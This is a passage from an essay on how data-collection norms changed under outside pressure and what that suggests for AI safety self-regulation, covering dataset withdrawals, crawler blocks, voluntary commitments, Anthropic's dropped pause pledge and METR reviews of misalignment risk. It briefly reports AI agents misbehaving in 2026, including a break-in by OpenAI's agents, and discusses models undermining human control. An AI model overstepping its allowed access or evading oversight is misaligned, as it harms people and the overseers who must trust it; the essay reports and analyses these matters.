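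Journals outside machine learning have sometimes been stricter. In 2019 a retired engineer downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children from the web, labelled half of them autistic, and posted them on Kaggle, Google's dataset-sharing site. When someone on the site raised the issue of consent, he replied that the pictures were all public. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* reports that Springer Nature began retracting 38 works based on the pictures in November 2025, citing unreliable labels and the lack of consent or ethical approval. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers later attached expressions of concern to all 25 articles its journals had published using the photographs, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*.

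Kaggle had removed the photographs in 2022, but copies stayed on the site until a journalist asked about them. In another case there, a complaint about copyright worked faster than one about quality. Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician, told Kaggle that a collection of faces supposedly showing stroke patients was worthless. It included celebrities and patients with a different condition. Kaggle left it up for months. Barnett then traced four of the pictures to a Canadian dental journal and prompted the journal to complain about copyright, and by July 2026 the dataset was gone (Retraction Watch, *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, 2026). Several of the pictures seem to show a girl whose doctors had obtained consent to publish them in the journal. Barnett said he would use the same approach again.

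Retraction Watch also mentions a preprint that defended its use of another doubtful Kaggle dataset by saying that more than 100 articles had used it. The preprint took that figure from Barnett's work criticising the dataset.

### What a newer dataset contains

CommonPool came out in April 2023, after most of these controversies. It lists links and captions for 12.8 billion images, drawn from Common Crawl much as LAION's were. By 2025, people had downloaded it or its subsets more than two million times. Two groups have examined it, which makes it a good test of how far practice had changed.

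Its makers had clearly listened to some of the criticism. They filtered out explicit images and ran a face detector over the rest, so that the download program blurs faces unless the user turns this off. Models trained on the blurred pictures did about as well as those trained on unblurred ones. Hugging Face, which hosts the list, offers people a tool to find and remove their own data. The makers also said in a datasheet that the collection very likely contained sensitive information.

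Hong and colleagues confirmed that it did. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1 percent of the list, searched the text in and around the pictures, and checked likely matches by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. From this sample they estimated that the full list links to at least 136,000 résumés of people who could be found online, and that the face detector had missed at least 100 million faces.

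Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for signs that owners had refused permission. They worked mostly with images that had English captions:

| Sign of refusal or ownership | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| A website's terms | About 60% of the images from the 50 largest hosts came from hosts that forbid scraping |
| A copyright notice in the caption, picture or file | About 122 million images in the full list |
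| A watermark (a visible ownership mark on the picture) | 9% to 13% of images |
| A robots.txt file that names OpenAI's crawler | 93% of images on such sites were completely off limits to it |

The 50 largest hosts supply about 45 percent of the English images, so at least a quarter of those images came from hosts that forbid scraping. This figure reflects the wishes of website companies more than those of photographers. A firm such as Pinterest may forbid scraping to protect its business, and a user who posted a picture there may not care. The figure can also understate objections to scraping, because many pictures sit on a storage company's servers. CommonPool records that address instead of the page where the picture appeared, so nobody can easily check the terms that applied there.

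None of the robots.txt files that mentioned Google's image crawler blocked it completely, while almost all of those that mentioned OpenAI's crawler did. Apparently site owners wanted people to find their pictures but didn't want companies to train on them. CommonPool's download program doesn't identify itself by any of the blocked names, so it can fetch the pictures anyway. One of its developers said that checking each site's current file wasn't practical, though the program does respect a request attached to an individual image.

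In fairness, CommonPool's makers relied on crawls from 2014 to 2022, before many owners had added these blocks. Lee and colleagues also found little overlap between the different kinds of copyright notice, and no standard that covers them all. But the makers released a list that sends each new user back to sites whose owners have since refused permission. Lee and colleagues worry that users will assume somebody has already dealt with consent.

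CommonPool was built with more concern for privacy than MS-Celeb-1M, which came with people's names. CommonPool's makers adopted safeguards that reduced accuracy only slightly, but they still collected people's data without asking.

### Blocked crawlers and paid licences

Website owners have changed practice without researchers' agreement. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, so that owners could exclude it. The following year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues checked about 14,000 sites that supply well-known text datasets. Within a year, owners had fully closed off about 5 percent of the text in C4, Google's filtered web crawl, and 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites. If terms of service are also counted, 45 percent of C4 was restricted.

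The blocks have continued to spread, but the trend is hard to measure because later counts, such as the 8 percent of text that Fan and colleagues had to drop, cover different collections. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Unlike robots.txt, its block doesn't rely on voluntary compliance.

Website owners often exclude non-profits along with the companies. In Lee and colleagues' sample, 89 percent of the images on sites that named Common Crawl's crawler were completely off limits to it. A university group that depends on Common Crawl therefore loses pages because of what OpenAI and others did, while a rich company can pay for them.

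Some AI companies do pay for content. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, and News Corp signed a deal in May 2024 that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times, which had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025. Lawsuits probably did more to raise the price and number of these deals than to start the practice. The first suits by authors against OpenAI came only weeks before the Associated Press deal, and negotiations usually take longer than that. AI companies also wanted fresh news for their chatbots to quote, which they couldn't get from an old crawl.

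### Companies disclose less

People who wanted to complain about a dataset first had to find out what was in it. Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed Books3 in the training data, and writers who sued the company cited the paper. Gizmodo points out that the Llama 2 paper, published in July 2023, mentioned only "a new mix of publicly available online data". OpenAI had already declined to describe GPT-4's training data that March, citing competition and safety.

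The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows the same thing on a larger scale. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. It fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The researchers had changed some of their questions and added new companies, which may account for part of the fall. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose most of this information if it wants to.

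Lawsuits are probably not the only reason companies keep their data secret. They also hide it from competitors, as OpenAI did with its book collections in 2020, years before any author sued. But anyone advising a company after 2023 could see that Meta's openness about Books3 had helped its opponents. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs might also make developers more secretive.

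All seven withdrawn datasets were public. Google's private collection of 300 million pictures may have had the same faults, but nobody outside the company could look through it and ask for its removal. Critics therefore mainly put pressure on people who had shared their data.

The European Union has tried to fix this with its AI Act, which requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, and applies from August 2027 to models already on the market. A company has to name the large public datasets it used and list the top tenth of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each. Smaller firms can list fewer. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that don't comply.

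A newspaper should be able to learn from these summaries whether a company scraped its site heavily, but a novelist won't be able to check whether her book was in the training data, since companies don't have to list individual works. Companies that would otherwise keep their data secret have to publish summaries too.

### Which changes each side can claim

People who credit the field can point out that nobody forced Duke, Stanford, Microsoft or MIT to withdraw their datasets. No court had ruled against them, and they could have waited for the publicity to pass. Prabhu and Birhane made their case at a computer vision conference, and Harvey could trace the face datasets because researchers publish what they use. The press coverage may also have worked only because attitudes inside the field had already shifted. There was no comparable outcry in 2016, when Microsoft released millions of photographs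 labelled with people's names.

The main evidence for outside pressure is timing. Tomasi had broken the ethics board's terms for years, EleutherAI had known that the writers whose books were in Books3 hadn't consented, and a conference had given LAION-5B an award. In each case the data stayed up until a newspaper, a rights holder or an abuse investigator stepped in. Researchers' attitudes may have shifted before then, but their continued use of DukeMTMC suggests that many had not changed their practices.

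Insiders deserve most of the credit for datasheets, conference checklists, blurred faces and the withdrawal of Tiny Images. They share the credit with outsiders for the changes to ImageNet. Outside pressure led to the removal of the face datasets of 2019, Books3 and LAION-5B, and it also explains the blocked crawlers, the European summaries and some of the licences.

The sacrifice each change required seems to explain much of this pattern. Insiders mostly made the easy changes and left the harder ones until somebody with legal or public leverage insisted. A datasheet takes some hours to write, and blurring faces barely affects accuracy. Tiny Images was twelve years old when it was withdrawn, and Microsoft said it had finished with its celebrity challenge. The best counterexample is Anthropic's decision in 2022 to restart a training run without the books from LibGen, if the company's account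 is accurate.

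## What this history suggests about safety norms

Researchers adopted datasheets and face blurring fairly readily, and neither required them to give up much. AI companies have since promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and in some cases hold back any they can't make safe. Holding back a model could mean stopping work on a valuable product while competitors carry on. These promises have mostly been voluntary, so they depend on self-regulation, as the treatment of training data mostly did.

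### Three expectations

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a scholar of media and politics, expects self-regulation to fail. He was answering an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he thinks a company's moral concerns and its self-interest can't be reconciled, and points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared outside monitoring by METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI models, to bank supervision. Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He was not writing about datasets, so applying his argument to them is an inference, but he would predict conduct like Meta's move from discussing licences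 to using LibGen.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that companies can also push each other to improve, in a "Race to the Top" that works partly through hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that there is also a race to the bottom. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives an example of companies changing course after visible problems. After a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The closest parallel in the history of datasets, again an inference, is the withdrawal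 of the face datasets soon after newspapers wrote about them.

The history of data collection may also be a poor guide to safety norms. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but people have made its points separately. Data collection harmed novelists and café customers and did almost no harm to the collectors. A company that loses control of a model, however, may be among the first to suffer, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. Safety norms would also require far fewer organisations to cooperate. Anyone with a spare hard disk could copy Books3, while GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train.

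Other differences make safety the harder case. A company would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, but it keeps the profit from taking the risk. An author who finds her book in a dataset can sue, but nobody can easily sue over a disaster before it happens. Smaller incidents can lead to lawsuits. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by the company's agents that July. Before an incident, outsiders have little evidence about the risk. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify.

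### The Pile and the claim that others can't be stopped

Gao and colleagues, who built the Pile, defended both their data and faster AI progress by arguing that holding back would achieve little. They said that most of the troubling material in the dataset was already in wide circulation. They also addressed the worry that the Pile might help very capable AI systems arrive sooner, before anyone knows how to align them with human interests. They replied that competition and curiosity make it extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to halt technological development, and that researchers can solve alignment only by building and testing systems.

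The two arguments differ in what a delay is worth. Delaying a pirated novel by a month does little for its author if it will be available anyway, but delaying a dangerous AI system by a month may be valuable because people can use the time to work on safeguards. So even if Gao and colleagues were right that nobody can halt AI, slowing it down may still be worthwhile. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants companies and governments to slow it.

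They also differ in how quickly somebody else would step in. Suppose the leading company pauses for $s$ weeks, its closest rival is $\ell$ weeks behind, and the rival carries on at the same speed. The date on which somebody first reaches a given level of ability then moves back by

$$\min(s, \ell)$$

For a pirated book, the lead $\ell$ is close to zero, since another site probably has a copy already. Amodei says that the American companies building leading AI models are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is twelve weeks ahead and pauses for six, it delays everyone by six weeks. If it has no lead, it delays nobody and falls behind. If all the companies pause together, the delay is the length of the pause, $s$, whoever is ahead.

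The claim that others will do it anyway was therefore more accurate for the books than it is for the most capable models, though Gao and colleagues overstated it even for the books. The claim also does more damage when applied to the most capable models, because a handful of companies can make it true by each believing it of the others. Gao and colleagues' point about testing is stronger, since researchers outside the big companies did need large models to study, and the Pile helped them train some. But that is a reason to give researchers access to large models, and it would apply even if everyone could agree to go slower.

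### How long the limits on GPT-2 lasted

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released the larger versions in May, August and November. By November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The researchers who could copy GPT-2 disagreed about whether to respect OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he would release his own attempt at it, but changed his mind after talking with OpenAI staff and others. He had come to think it was worth establishing a habit of caution before more dangerous models arrived. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent Brown University graduates, released a copy to show that withholding GPT-2 no longer kept it from anyone with a modest budget. They said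 anyone could make one for about $50,000 of computing time. Leahy later helped found EleutherAI and co-wrote the Pile paper.

OpenAI's limit lasted about six months before outsiders got around it. Nobody can show that the delay prevented any harm. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting, and the limit might have lasted longer if a copy had cost $50 million.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all sixteen on what they had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, and the average was about half. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,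 and eleven of them scored zero.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because the company may protect its weights without describing how. The researchers say that the commitments were often too vague to tell what would satisfy them, and that nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. Datasheets could be vague too, but conference reviewers could at least see them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and three colleagues scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries.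 The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent. The criteria were stricter than anything the companies had signed, so the scores are evidence that the frameworks were weak, not that companies had broken the agreement.

The White House tried again on 29 September 2026, when six AI companies signed another voluntary accord, this one on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

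### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't meet those requirements. No government had asked for this commitment when Anthropic made it. The company dropped it in version 3.0, which it announced on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

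Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly given itself the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

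These statements closely resemble what Gao and colleagues wrote about the Pile, but Anthropic's are more plausible in one respect, because a company that pauses for a year could lose its customers and its influence over everyone else, while a dataset maker who left out Books3 would have lost only some fiction. But Anthropic knew about competition in 2023, and the purpose of promising in advance was to bind itself when the promise became hard to keep, so this is strong evidence for Karpf's view.

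There is also evidence that self-regulation can help. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that requirements changed when they became inconvenient, but he still credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE then put the idea of a framework into law. Companies were more willing to copy the frameworks than the promise to stop, but legislators could build on the frameworks to write laws that companies can't drop when they become inconvenient.

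Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October 2026 after Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of the company's retreats. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei cited sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting SB 53, restricting answers about biology and delaying a powerful model. He also defended the change to the pause commitment as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the safety measures were sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

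### Moonshot's missing training data

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

Moonshot had to build any safeguard into the model before publishing its weights in November because, as with Books3, nobody can recall downloaded copies. It chose a safeguard that it could not easily remove later under pressure, although someone who bought computing time could presumably train some of the missing skills back in. This is good evidence that a company in a close race will accept a modest loss for safety, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot would have withheld the model, which was still much better at hacking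 than the previous one.

### Checks that need the company's permission

Outsiders could examine ImageNet and Books3 without permission because the files were public. They can't examine an unreleased model, or how a company supervises its AI agents, unless the company gives them access. METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 are a test of how well reviews that depend on such access work.

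In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this unflattering review and did neither, which counts in its favour. But the reviewers had worked only from the company's own report, much as an ethics board works from what researchers choose to submit.

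METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the danger was low, but adds that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers.

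That is a reasonable concern, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that the review is meant to make safer. But competition also limits what an outside review can show. METR did secure the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Other companies have also become a little more open. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot risk assessment early in 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four took part voluntarily, and METR can't fine them.

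### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to work on alignment and related projects. Nine months earlier it had given up its promise to pause, partly because pausing seemed pointless if competitors did not, so the delay is hard to reconcile with the view that competition always overrides safety concerns.

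The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, tried to work out how much difference the delay would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these medians from its model:

| Measure | Effect of the measure |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
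| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

The first figure is so small because Anthropic did not stop the rest of its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, and the run will presumably benefit from those improvements when it starts. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the delay, and their estimates are highly uncertain. The estimate for the 14-day wait also assumes that the wait stays in place throughout "takeoff", the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

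Measuring the delay in days leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks spent fixing a serious weakness in its security could be very valuable even if powerful AI arrives almost on schedule. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for what it did and why, as they do with its account of restarting a training run in 2022 without the LibGen books.

Lifland and colleagues would go much further. They want AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. They would also rather let the government block a dangerous model than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits themselves.

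### Medicine and recombinant DNA

Doctors had ethical principles for research on paper long before they had effective rules. The Nuremberg Code dates from 1947, and the World Medical Association adopted a declaration on research ethics in 1964. Yet the US Public Health Service continued a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, that it had begun in 1932. It was observing about 400 Black men with syphilis without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard treatment. Peter Buxtun, an employee, objected from 1966 onwards, but the study ended only after the Associated Press reported it in July 1972. Two years later Congress passed a law that led to compulsory ethics boards for federally funded research on people.

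This closely resembles DukeMTMC and Books3, where somebody inside knew of a problem but little changed until outsiders found out. Medicine then went further than machine learning has, because an institution that ignores the rules can lose its federal research money.

Biologists did better with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to put off experiments that they feared could create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976 and made following them a condition of its grants.

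Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments before anyone had been harmed, which shows that a field can restrain itself without first causing harm. But circumstances were favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, the moratorium lasted only about seven months, and there was no industry yet to lose money. The scientists would also have been the first people infected by anything dangerous they created. Lawyers at the Asilomar meeting warned them that they could be liable for accidents, and many feared that Congress would step in if they did nothing.

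### Which conditions matter

| Case | Visible harm beforehand? | Who had to comply | Cost | Outside check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | No | A small number of laboratories | Months of delay | None at first; then funders | Held |
| Consent in US medicine before 1974 | Yes, though few people knew | Thousands of researchers | Giving up some studies | Weak | Often failed |
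| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | No | Anyone with $50,000 | Low | None | Held for about six months |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Little | 16 companies | Varied | None | Uneven compliance |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | No | One company | Potentially very high | Limited | Dropped in 2026 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 2026 | Smaller incidents | One company | At least six weeks | METR, by permission | Due to end in January |

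With so few cases, and conditions that tend to occur together, nobody can separate their effects with much confidence. The evidence is still strongest that norms hold when following them requires little sacrifice. Scientists and companies usually kept to limits that delayed them by weeks or lowered a test score by a few points, and Anthropic dropped the one that could have made it lose its position. This is worrying for safety because a pause probably requires the most sacrifice when it matters most.

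There is good evidence that outside checks work when the checker can penalize people who don't comply. Grant conditions changed practice in medicine and genetics, and a legal demand from Rights Alliance led to the removal of the main copy of Books3. METR's reviews produced information that nobody else had, but it is too early to say whether publicity alone will make a company change its behavior when its profits are at stake.

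Visible harm speeds up a response, as it did after the Tuskegee report and apparently after the agent incidents of 2026. But the DNA moratorium, which scientists adopted before any known harm, is a good reason to think visible harm isn't necessary. Waiting for it would also be a poor plan for any failure that does its worst damage the first time.

Having few actors helps, but it isn't enough when they are racing each other. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies backed Amodei's call in September 2026, as one would expect from people who want a common rule but won't go first. Amodei estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months, so even a perfect agreement among the American companies could delay the most capable models by about a year at most if China did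 not join.
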